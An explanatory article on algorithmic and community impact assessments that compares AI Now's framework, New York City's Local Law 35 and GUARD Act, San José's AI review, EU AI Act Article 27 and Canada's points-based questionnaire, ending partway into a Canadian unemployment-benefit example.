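# Community Impact Reports and Algorithmic Impact Assessments Required by Funders and Local Governments

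## What impact reports and algorithmic impact assessments are

A city wants to buy software that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to be fraudulent, so its investigators know which to check first. Before signing the contract, the benefits department would have to write down what data the ranking draws on, how often it flags honest claimants, which groups it flags most, and what a claimant can do about a mistake. The officials who approve the purchase would read the answers. If the city publishes them, claimants and the organisations that represent them would read them too.

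An algorithmic impact assessment is a written analysis of how an automated system is likely to affect people, done before or during the system's use. The public body that will use the system (the agency) usually writes it, with facts from the company that sells the system (the vendor). *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes the name as an umbrella term for a range of processes and documents, including the Canadian government's checklist-style questionnaire.

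A surveillance impact report is narrower. Some US cities, including Seattle, require one before a department may acquire or use surveillance technology. Such a law can cover a police drone even if no software ranks or scores anybody.

"Community impact report" is a looser term with no fixed legal meaning, and people use it and similar terms for at least three different things. One is a report on a surveillance tool. London's Metropolitan Police wrote a "community impact assessment" for its use of live facial recognition in Lewisham. The technology compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Computer Weekly obtained the assessment and found evidence of minimal direct consultation with residents (*Met Police challenged on claim LFR supported by 'majority of Lewisham residents'*). The Metropolitan Police also lists a data protection impact assessment and an equality impact assessment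 for the same technology.

Other reports of this kind concern buildings. *Chapter 5.35* of one American city's code requires the developer of a new store larger than 30,000 square feet to pay for an economic impact report by an independent consultant, whom a city official chooses. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, wants local governments to require an environmental and displacement report from anyone applying to build a data centre. Other reports describe what a grant achieved after the money has been spent. Prince George's County requires grant recipients to submit a final summary of outcomes (*Are there any reporting requirements?*), and the City of Welland has a form on which recipients describe the benefits "to the target audience or community". Anyone whom a city or funder asks for a "community impact report" should therefore first find out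 which law or grant condition requires it.

Several neighbouring documents cover part of the same ground:

- A bias audit tests whether a system's results differ between groups such as sexes or races.
- A privacy impact assessment records how an organisation collects, handles and protects personal information.
- A vendor's fact sheet describes the product, whichever customer buys it and whatever that customer does with it.
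- An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that a government uses.

Audits and assessments are the terms people confuse most often. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 study by the New York research institute Data & Society, explains the difference with what it calls the specification dilemma, meaning that a system can do harm by failing or by working exactly as its makers intended. Facial recognition that misidentifies Black faces more often than white ones can lead to wrongful arrests, and an audit of error rates would catch that disparity. But the audit would not show that facial recognition can frighten people away from a protest even when it identifies everyone correctly.

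### From environmental review to algorithms

The idea of requiring public bodies to write down a plan's consequences before carrying it out comes from US environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to examine how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment". For major projects, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement. The requirement also applies to private companies when they need federal money or a federal permit.

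Data & Society gives an example from 2014, when the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired consultants, who recorded the state of the air, soil and water, looked for endangered species and historic remains, and graded the likely damage by severity. They compared the plan with a smaller version and with no drilling, and they recommended mitigation, meaning measures to reduce the damage. The federal Bureau of Land Management then published the document, took public comments and issued the permit. This process included nearly everything that people now propose for algorithms: a description of the project, a comparison with alternatives, a public document and a decision by somebody other than the developer.

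Privacy law adopted impact assessments but dropped some of the oversight. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies must conduct a privacy impact assessment when they launch or change a process that handles personal information. As Metcalf, Moss and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, the agency assesses itself and declares its own assessment adequate. No separate permitting body oversees it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation later extended a similar duty to private companies but did not require them to publish the results.

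Requiring an assessment appeals to lawmakers partly because they don't need to understand the technology in detail. In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021) start with the common complaint that members of Congress know too little to deal with technology companies, and ask why anyone should expect them to become experts themselves. A law that requires an assessment leaves the technical questions to people who can investigate them case by case.

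Andrew Selbst, a law professor, proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing in 2017. Most later discussion goes back to the version the AI Now Institute published in April 2018. At that time few US agencies had an explicit duty to disclose their automated systems, and the public knew only what journalists, researchers and records requests had turned up. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) describes a University of Maryland class that asked all fifty states for records on algorithms that predict reoffending. The replies varied so much that the students could hardly compare them, and the students sometimes had to explain to records officials what a criminal justice algorithm was.

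### AI Now's five steps

The framework begins with a review before purchase, because the agency can still decline the system then. Officials can raise concerns while the terms are open, and elected representatives can object before the system affects anyone. Reisman and colleagues insist that the review apply however an agency acquires a system, since some systems bypass ordinary purchasing. The data analysis company Palantir gave its software to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Seattle's police acquired a drone with a federal grant. In the benefits case, a free trial from a vendor would need the same review as a contract.

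The agency then makes four disclosures in a set order. First, it publishes its definition of an "automated decision system". Second, it describes each system it has or wants, including its purpose, reach, rules of use and timetable. Third, it assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and says how it will address each problem. Finally, it explains how outside researchers will get access once the system is running.

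The definition comes first because everything else depends on it. It should be narrow enough that the agency doesn't have to assess its spell-checker, but broad enough to cover software that assigns children to schools. An agency that thinks it has no such systems must still publish its definition, so that outsiders can judge whether the claim is reasonable. Researchers get access because some problems are visible only across many decisions. An explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that more than 80 percent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men.

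A period of public comment follows, since an agency can be badly wrong about people it does not know well. As a warning, the framework cites a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to foresee that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement over the plan. Agencies may take comments on the whole document at once or on each part in turn. Reisman and colleagues see some advantage in settling the definition and the list of systems before debate about effects begins.

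After the comments, the public has a period to challenge the agency, first before an oversight body and then in court if the agency does not fix the problem. According to the framework, the assessment could become a formality without this step. Grounds for a challenge include a system that the agency failed to disclose, a vendor's sweeping trade secrecy claim that the agency accepted, and a serious concern that the agency missed or ignored in its self-assessment. Under the proposal, people should also be able to stop a system that does not benefit the communities it affects, even if the agency has completed the paperwork correctly. This goes well beyond the proposal's environmental model.

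The last step is renewal, perhaps every two years, with new rounds of comment and challenge, because systems, their surroundings and the methods for testing them change. If nothing significant has changed, a short update is enough.

Reisman and colleagues admit that outside review could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities. They suggest paying for it through an independent office, similar to an inspector general. The framework was a proposal, and a government can use the name "algorithmic impact assessment" without adopting the five steps.

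### What any assessment scheme has to settle

AI Now described one design. Data & Society compared five older kinds of assessment (environmental, fiscal, human rights, privacy, and data protection) and listed ten components that they all share. It deliberately recommended no single arrangement, but the list works well as a set of questions to ask about any local rule.

| Component | What it settles | One way it fails |
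|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm stands behind the assessment | The law is vague, or nobody funds the work |
| Actor and forum | Who must give an account, and who can demand changes | Both sit in the same organisation |
| Catalysing event (the trigger) | What sets off the duty to assess | Exemptions let whole categories through |
| Time frame | When the work happens, and how often | It comes too early to be accurate or too late to help |
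| Public access | Who can read the report and its evidence | Secrecy, or language that lay readers cannot follow |
| Public consultation | Whom the assessors hear | A hearing that has no effect |
| Method | How assessors estimate the effects | A checklist that never engages with the outside world |
| Assessors | Who does the work | They depend on the goodwill of the industry they assess |
| Impacts | Which effects count, and how to measure them | Some harms fit no common measure |
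| Harms and redress | What people can do when the system hurts them | They have no way to report a harm that nobody foresaw |

The terms "actor" and "forum" come from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In Wyoming, Anadarko was the actor and the Bureau of Land Management was the forum. If a benefits department writes an assessment and its own director approves it, the department is both actor and forum, and Metcalf and colleagues would say there is no accountability, however thorough the document is. An outside forum also has limits. When Menlo Park, California, considered a large building project in 2016, its council commissioned consultants to estimate the effects on the city's budget. The council could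 refuse the developer, but residents who disliked the decision had no remedy except the next election.

The other is the difference between an impact, which an assessor can measure, and a harm, which a person suffers. In Data & Society's example of a hiring algorithm, the impact is unequal error rates for men and women, and the harm is unfairly losing the job. For the benefits system, the impact might be a higher rate of false alarms among single parents, and the harm a month without rent money. The impacts an assessment reports can differ greatly from the harms people suffer. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in the violence in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants reported effects on security, privacy and standard of living but never used the word "refugee".

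### How an assessment could change a decision

A report has no force of its own, so it matters how anyone expects it to alter what an agency buys or builds.

One hope is that writing the assessment makes the agency think. Staff who have to state how often the ranking flags honest claimants must first find out, and they learn to ask vendors better questions next time. Reisman and colleagues note that environmental impact statements have been credited with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values. An assessment can have this effect without publication or a court's involvement, but only if the agency does the thinking while the design can still change. Critics of US privacy assessments complain that an agency may complete one at any point before launch, when little can still be changed. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, suggests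 that regulators study how firms develop their products and look for "pause points" at which firms can hand over information.

An assessment can also inform the public. New Orleans let its contract with Palantir expire after reporters revealed the police department's predictive system, and Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment would have brought out the objections earlier. That is plausible, but the case shows only that exposure can end a contract. The reporters also wrote for ordinary readers, which people who write official assessments often do not.

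A council can also reject a purchase because of what it reads in an assessment, and people harmed by a project can argue in court that the assessment was inadequate. Data & Society cites the Dakota Access oil pipeline, whose environmental review a federal court found inadequate. Opponents of other projects have often succeeded in the same way, according to the National Law Review.

The US Supreme Court made that harder in May 2025. A lower court had faulted the 3,600-page environmental statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah because it left out the effects of related oil projects elsewhere. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 and held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in such cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The opinion describes the act as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted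 in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. Even a deficient statement no longer automatically undoes a project's approval, the law firm Hogan Lovells explains.

The decision interprets only the environmental act, so the effect of a city's rule on algorithms depends on that rule's wording. But if a city copies only the duty to write a report, a resident who sues may win, at most, a better report. A 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, instead requires the county's elected board to explicitly approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it.

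## Which local rules require an assessment, and for which systems

The Santa Clara and Seattle laws cover only surveillance technology. Rules that cover other AI systems, such as the benefits department's fraud ranking, are newer and rarer. According to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026), New York is one of only a few cities that even publish a list of exactly which algorithms their agencies use. The table compares five rules as of December 2026. Two require a list but no assessment, and the European rule does not apply yet.

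| Place | Rule | Year | What triggers it | Who writes | Who decides | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 35 | 2022 | An agency used an algorithmic tool during the year | The agency | Nobody; the tool needs no approval | A yearly list of tools |
| New York City | GUARD Act (Local Laws 188, 193 and 195) | 2025 | An agency plans to deploy an algorithmic tool | The new Office of Algorithmic Accountability | The office can take "corrective action" | A list of the systems it has assessed |
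| San José | AI Policy 1.7.12 | 2024 | A department wants to buy an AI system; medium and high risks need the full assessment | The department, with a fact sheet from the vendor | The city's privacy and cybersecurity offices, sometimes the council | The completed forms and an inventory |
| San Francisco | Chapter 22J | 2024 | A department uses or is considering an AI technology | The department | The technology department reviews the entries | An inventory, with an update every two years |
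| European Union | AI Act, Article 27 | 2024, applying from 2 December 2027 | A public body is about to use a high-risk system for the first time | The public body | The public body, which then notifies a regulator | A summary in an EU database |

Other places have adopted parts of this approach. San Diego County's *Artificial intelligence* page describes a policy that commits the county to risk reviews, and lists the systems in use. *The Race to Regulate* (Kring-Schreifels, 2026) reports that Lebanon, New Hampshire, keeps an algorithm register and that Washington, D.C., holds public listening sessions on how its government should use AI. Neither a register nor a listening session requires anyone to assess how a particular system will affect people.

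The San Francisco Board of Supervisors said it required an AI inventory because most city departments have their own technology staff, and in 2024 the central Department of Technology did not generally know which AI products they were using. Departments must report each technology's purpose, accuracy, biases and limits, among other things, which is more than New York requires. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)* has 22 columns for this information. A department that fills in the accuracy and bias columns honestly has already done some of the work of an assessment.

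### New York City's yearly list

Local Law 35 requires every New York City agency to report once a year on each "algorithmic tool" it has used, even if it used the tool only once. The council passed the law in December 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned in January 2022 (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 35 of 2022*, 2022), so some city documents date it to 2021.

The agency must report the tool's name and a short description, its purpose, the type and source of its data, how the agency uses the results, what any vendor did, and when the agency first used the tool. An office the mayor chooses compiles the answers and sends them to the mayor and the council speaker by 31 March. Agencies may withhold information if disclosing it would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an investigation. The text, which AGORA's *New York City Council No. 1806-A* reproduces in full,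 sets no penalty for omitting a tool.

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation runs the process. It breaks the legal definition into three tests, and an agency only has to report a tool that meets all of them:

- Data analysis: the tool uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method.
- Decision-making: it makes decisions about policies and how to carry them out, or helps to make them.
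- Public impact: those decisions materially affect people's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including their access to city services.

The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's latest *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), published in March, covers 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 listed a total of 86 tools. The health department listed the most (17), followed by the Mayor's Office (12), and the police department listed three. The first report, for 2022, included 31 tools from 11 agencies, and the report for 2024 included 55 tools.

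Some of the long-term growth may come from asking more agencies to take part. A city official told the council in October 2024 that the office had worked with 45 agencies the year before and had recently invited 24 more offices, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). But that can't explain the jump in 2025, when the process added only two new agencies, which listed two tools between them. The other agencies either used more tools or disclosed more of those they had.

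An entry on the list shows that a tool exists and roughly what it does. It is not an assessment, because the agency does not have to estimate the tool's effects on people. For example, the first entry in the 2026 report covers a model that the Administration for Children's Services, the city's child welfare agency, has used since 2018 to predict which children under investigation will be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The agency's quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, and the model helps choose which ones.

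The agency discloses far more about this tool than the law requires. It reports that it trained the model on 815,284 past observations, that staff do not see the scores, and that the ranking only selects cases for an extra check. It does not give an error rate, a comparison between Black and white families, or a way for a family to object, all of which an assessment would need. Kring-Schreifels recounts an investigation by the news site The Markup into a risk-scoring algorithm at the same agency. The algorithm used 279 variables, including a family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. Agency staff have also admitted that the agency has been more punitive towards Black families. The agency has since retrained its model, so the variables may have changed, but the entry does not show whether the model still uses neighbourhood.

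The list also comes out too late to influence a launch. In February 2025 the same agency began ranking families in its prevention services by their risk of a future investigation, so that senior staff could send specialists to planning meetings with the highest-risk families. The report that includes this model appeared 13 months later.

### The GUARD Act

The city council tried to add the missing assessment with the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure), a package of three bills it passed unanimously on 25 November 2025. City & State (2025) counted this as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate how the city government uses algorithms. All three are now law, as Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 (intro.nyc, *Local Laws of 2025*).

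Local Law 188 creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to the bill summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office assesses the risks of a tool before an agency deploys it, takes questions and complaints from the public, and carries out "corrective action". It also summarises its results for the council and the mayor. According to the New York City Council (2025), the office sets basic standards under Local Law 193 for agencies that develop, buy or use AI that affects the public, and under Local Law 195 it publishes a list of the systems it has assessed before deployment.

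Unlike US privacy assessments, these come from an office outside the agency, though within the same city government. The public gets a list of the assessed systems but not the assessments themselves, which is less than AI Now wanted.

The office's power depends on what "corrective action" means, which could range from a written recommendation to an order to switch a tool off. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, asked the council to give the office enforcement authority, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro* (2024). The city's technology officials objected to the office for other reasons. In citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024), Alex Foard argues that the bill could dismantle a risk review the officials were already developing, along with the staffing for Local Law 35, and that the office would take over some of the work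 of the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Anyone preparing for a GUARD Act assessment should work from the enacted law. An early draft, New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, still circulates. It requires the office to report within a year and then every quarter, but the council amended the bill before passing it.

Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored the bill, intends the new office to take over Local Law 35, according to a second release from the New York City Council (2025). But the Office of Technology and Innovation still published the list in March 2026. That August, the state comptroller found that the city had only partially implemented 2023 recommendations on AI, according to McDonough (2026) in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. Gutiérrez told Kring-Schreifels the same month, "We do need to audit more."

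intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 287* (2026) describes a pending bill that would require the city's technology department to carry out a "gendered impact assessment" of certain algorithmic tools every two years. The department would consult labour organisations, gender equity experts and affected communities, and examine whether the use of gender in these tools may lead to unequal effects. Its report would list the tools that use gender data and recommend mitigation. Council member Farah Louis introduced the bill in January 2026, and it went to the technology committee.

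The bill's focus on gender data may be too narrow. A benefits model that never receives a claimant's sex can still flag women more often if it treats part-time work or a recent change of household as suspicious. The department will miss that model if it looks only at tools that take gender as an input.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, where Local Law 144 already requires bias audits. The technology department must report within three months of completing the study, but Local Law 25 sets no deadline for completing it.

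### San José's review before purchase

San José reviews an AI system before buying it. The city's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires anyone who purchases, configures, develops or uses an AI system for the city to conduct an "AI Review" of its risks. The policy, which took effect on 28 June 2024, is an administrative rule signed by the city manager and the head of the technology department, not an ordinance. An employee who breaks it can lose their job and a vendor can face a claim for damages, but the policy gives residents no procedure for challenging a review.

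The City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024) explains how the review works. If the benefits department were in San José, it would take its proposal to buy the fraud ranking to the city's digital privacy officer, who works in the technology department. Staff check whether a product counts as AI by asking three questions, and a yes to any of them may be enough. They ask whether it uses data to provide predictions, recommendations, insights or decisions, and whether it augments or replaces human decision-making. They also ask whether the company's marketing uses words such as "personalized", "tailored" and "adaptive", which is a crude test but one a purchasing clerk can apply by reading a brochure.

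The privacy officer then estimates the risk based on whether people can opt out and how severe the harm could be. Severity depends on the type of output, the human oversight, the area of life affected, how long the effect lasts, and whether it can be reversed. A decision is riskier than a forecast, and an effect on civil rights is riskier than one on recreation. As a rule of thumb, the officer chooses the higher level when the level is unclear.

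Low-risk systems can skip the full review. For the rest, the department completes an impact assessment form. Among other things, it has to explain:

- why it chose automation and which other approaches it considered
- whom the system will affect, and whether they are likely to include children
- what could go wrong if the system is inaccurate
- how residents could learn of an error and appeal against it
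- how the city would keep the service running without the system
- who has the authority to stop it

The vendor supplies a fact sheet, and the privacy officer consults residents if the system is risky enough or of particular public interest. The privacy officer and the cybersecurity office then approve or reject the proposal, and the chief information officer can refer it to a council committee. After approval, the city publishes the form and the fact sheet and adds the system to its public inventory. If the city has set rules for the system's data, the department must also file a short annual report.

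City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* explains past decisions, including some that rejected a technology outright because it conflicted with the city's privacy policy. The AI policy also prohibits certain uses, even if a department assesses them carefully. These include emotion analysis, social scoring, and fully automated decisions that substantially affect people's rights without meaningful human oversight.

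The policy covers any use of AI, but the handbook's review process has gaps. The process begins when a department asks to buy something or a vendor updates a product. Software provided for free, as Palantir's was in New Orleans, might never produce a purchase request. The handbook also leaves staff to decide whether to review AI tools that consultants use to analyse data or write reports for the city.

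The reviewers are also less independent than New York's new office is meant to be, because the chief information officer, who runs the city's technology projects, appoints the privacy officer. Even so, the decision is made outside the department that wants the system.

### The European duty on public bodies

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require municipalities to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a "high-risk" AI system for the first time. The requirement also covers other public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

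Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses, including deciding who gets public benefits, selecting job applicants and admitting students. Systems that control road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity are also high-risk, but Article 27 exempts them from its assessment requirement.

The public body must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system. It must identify the people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, set out the human oversight, and explain what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national regulator, but does not need the regulator's permission to go ahead. The Act as passed in 2024 also requires public bodies to put a summary of their findings in an EU database, which has a non-public section for uses such as policing.

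These requirements do not bind municipalities yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, whether a city that introduces a fraud ranking must assess it depends on data protection law, which already requires an assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

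The fundamental rights assessment overlaps with the data protection assessment, and the amending law lets public bodies cross-reference the latter in the former. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the fundamental rights assessment, which had come under pressure, but fears that cross-referencing will become a shortcut that narrows the work to data protection risks. For example, a benefits department could store claimants' data securely and use only what it needs, but still send most of its investigators to single parents.

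### A fraud score, a chatbot and a spreadsheet under three rules

The rules differ in which technology they cover, what event triggers an assessment and how serious the effect has to be. Three systems in the same city hall illustrate why these differences matter. The first is the fraud score, a model trained on past cases that ranks benefit claims for human investigators. The second is a chatbot that answers questions about building permits but does not process applications. The third is a spreadsheet in which a benefits officer gives claims points for a recent change of address or a missed appointment, and a formula flags any claim above a certain total for investigation.

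| System | Local Law 35 | San José's AI Review | Article 27, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | Must be on the list | Full assessment | Full assessment, very probably |
| Permit chatbot | Arguable | Risk analysis, probably a full assessment | No assessment |
| Spreadsheet formula | Probably not on the list | Optional | No assessment |

All three rules cover the fraud score, or come very close to covering it. In New York, the score analyses data, helps decide whom to investigate, and affects people's benefits, and Local Law 35 mentions risk scores as an example. In San José, claimants can't opt out, which points to high risk, and the handbook's examples of high-risk areas include automated benefit distribution and audits. The department might argue for medium risk because people make the final decision, as in the handbook's example of a model that evaluates loan applications,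 but it would have to complete the form either way.

Under the European rule, the city's lawyers could argue that the score is used only to select claims for checks, not to decide eligibility. This argument is weak if the checks lead to benefit cuts or repayment demands, since Annex III covers systems used to reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but never a system listed in Annex III that profiles individuals.

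The rules differ on whether they cover the chatbot. It meets New York's first test because it uses AI, but it is doubtful that it meets the second, because it explains the permit rules rather than applying them. An agency that reads the law strictly could leave it off the list. Someone who builds an extension after getting wrong advice from the chatbot would still face the consequences.

San José would at least analyse the risk of a permit chatbot. The handbook discusses a similar chatbot that tells residents how to apply for social welfare programmes, but does not settle whether its risk is medium or high. Permits matter less than welfare to most people, but a medium risk is enough to require the full assessment. Annex III of the AI Act does not include chatbots that only provide information, though a different part of the Act requires that people know they are talking to a machine.

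The spreadsheet does the same job as the fraud score, and may well do it worse, but it is largely exempt from Local Law 35, which excludes "basic computerized processes" and names spreadsheets among them. The exclusion has a condition that the tool "does not materially affect" the public's rights or benefits, and a claimant's lawyer could argue that this applies to spreadsheets too. Even then, the law would cover the spreadsheet only if its formula came from predictive analytics or a similar method. It arguably did if the officer worked out the points from data on past fraud, but it did not if the officer guessed them.

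In San José, the formula replaces some human judgement, so the answer to one of the three questions for identifying AI is yes, but the handbook makes review optional for strictly rule-based logic. The officer also has not bought anything. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules people have written.

### Wide and narrow definitions

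Spreadsheets are the best argument for a broad definition of covered systems. A claimant who loses a month's rent money is equally harmed whether a formula or a learned model flagged the claim. A narrow definition would also give departments a reason to replace a tested model with made-up point scores, since the switch could let them avoid an assessment.

Narrow definitions also let officials decide that they have nothing to report. In 2025, California's state government had to disclose for the first time the automated systems it used for important decisions about people, and officials reported none. A year later they reported six, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). One predicts whether people in prison will reoffend, and another evaluates whether unemployment claims are fraudulent. These uses are among the most familiar examples in the debate, so confusion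 over an obscure borderline case is unlikely to explain the first answer.

The argument for a narrow definition is that assessments take time from people who understand the service, the data and the law, and a city has few of them. New York's list grew by 31 tools in 2025 under a definition that excludes a good deal of AI. If all of those were new, the Office of Algorithmic Accountability would have had to finish an assessment about every eight working days. If the definition covered every formula that affects a resident, the office would either fall years behind or start approving forms without reading them, giving a fraud score as little scrutiny as a parking spreadsheet.

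San José's answer is to define AI widely, screen everything briefly and keep the long form for the riskier systems.

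## Scoring a system's risk with Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government rates a system's risk by adding up points, whereas San José's privacy officer weighs a handful of factors. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire in which each answer has a fixed value. The total places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own required safeguards. The assessment is mandatory for federal departments but not for cities. It is the most fully specified assessment in use, and any city can copy its code for free.

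The obligation comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees how the federal government runs, issued the directive, and its staff, the Secretariat, maintain the questionnaire. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, plus older ones they have significantly changed. It covers these systems if they make or support an "administrative decision", one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system counts even if it only produces a score and an officer makes the final decision.

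The directive applies to systems that assist or replace human judgement, whether or not they use AI. It would therefore probably cover the benefits officer's spreadsheet, which New York's and Europe's rules largely do not. A formula built on an officer's own sense of what looks suspicious assists or replaces judgement, but one that applies an age limit straight from a regulation does not. The fraud score is also clearly covered. The permit chatbot probably is not, because the guide excludes chatbots that direct people to government websites.

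### How the points add up

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 risk questions in six areas. Their points make up the raw impact score, which can reach 169. The last column of the table gives scores for an imaginary system.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
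| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, the groups the service reaches | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | What it does, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | Secrecy, how hard it is to explain, use of traits such as race or sex | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The field, such as social assistance or policing | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 | 28 |
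| Data | Personal information, sources, bias, security | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 93 |

Another 41 questions cover mitigation and produce a separate mitigation score of up to 77 points. Four, worth 10 points, are about consultation. The other 37, worth 67 points, are about data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping a record of the system's decisions and giving people a way to challenge them.

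If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, it reduces the raw impact score by 15%. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The result is the current score, and the current score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level.

The Secretariat's staff set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, according to two of the officials in charge (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*). The scale therefore reflects the staff's priorities, and a system with 80 points is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one with 40.

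A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, and publishes the second version. Many questions therefore have a different wording for each stage. During design, the department says whether it will test its data for bias, and before launch it says whether it has a process for doing so. The risk level calculated during design can thus depend partly on measures the department has only promised to take.

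### What each level requires

The impact levels are defined as percentage ranges, but the tool shows scores in points. A user complained on GitHub, where the tool's code is hosted, that people found this hard to follow. The user calculated that in an older version, with a maximum of 126 points, Level I ran from 0 to 31 and Level II from 32 to 63. The table applies the same conversion to the current maximum of 169. The duties come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department should check them against the wording now in force.

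| Level | Score | Peer review | Notice | Human involvement | Explanation | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% (0–42 points) | None | None | The system may decide alone | A general explanation of common results, published online | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% (43–84) | At least one expert | In plain language, wherever people use the service | The system may decide alone | An explanation to each person refused a benefit or service | None |
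| III (high) | 51–75% (85–126) | At least one expert | As Level II, plus published documentation about the system | A person must make the final decision | As Level II | The department's most senior civil servant |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% (127–169) | At least two experts | As Level III | As Level III | As Level II | The Treasury Board |

At every level, a department must consult its lawyers, test for bias, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

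Peer review is the main outside check on the score. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer starts by comparing the department's answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they don't match, the reviewer should wait until the department has dealt with the discrepancy before continuing. The reviewer then looks at the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security. At Level IV, reviewers must produce at least two independent reports.

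The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must declare any conflict of interest, including payment for the review itself. But the department chooses the reviewer and can reject the recommendations if it gives a reason. It must publish the report, or at least a plain-language summary, before launch. A city that copies the scheme could make the review more independent by letting its auditor or council choose the reviewer.

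### A worked score

The imaginary system has 93 points out of 169, or 55%, which is Level III. Suppose the department has earned 62 of the 77 mitigation points. The threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6, so the department qualifies for the deduction. It multiplies 93 by 0.85 and gets about 79 points, or 47%, which is Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

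This assumes that the tool subtracts 15% of the system's own raw score, which is the natural reading of the Secretariat's instructions. If it subtracted 15% of the maximum score instead, the system would drop to about 68 points, or 40%, which is also Level II. A city that plans to reuse the code can check which method the tool uses by entering a test case with every mitigation measure in place and comparing the raw and current scores on the results page.

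That one mitigation point has large consequences. At Level III, a person must make the final decision and the department's most senior civil servant must approve the system, while a Level II system may make the final decision without human involvement and needs no approval.

The deduction matters even more at the top of the scale. It moves systems with raw scores of 127 to 149, more than half of the Level IV range, down to Level III. Their departments then no longer need a second expert or the Treasury Board's approval.

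The argument for rewarding mitigation is that well-designed safeguards make a system less dangerous, and departments need a reason to build them early. But the rule gives no credit for partial effort, so a department with 20 mitigation points gets the same result as one with 61. A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anybody, because the 67 points outside the consultation area are enough to pass the threshold. A deduction that grew with the mitigation score would remove the sudden jump, although a small change in score could still move a system from one level to another.

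### A published result two points below Level II

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* contains every answer the department gave about a model for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. Officers have to recalculate a claim when new information arrives. They have done about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and the annual number rose to more than 1.7 million during the pandemic.

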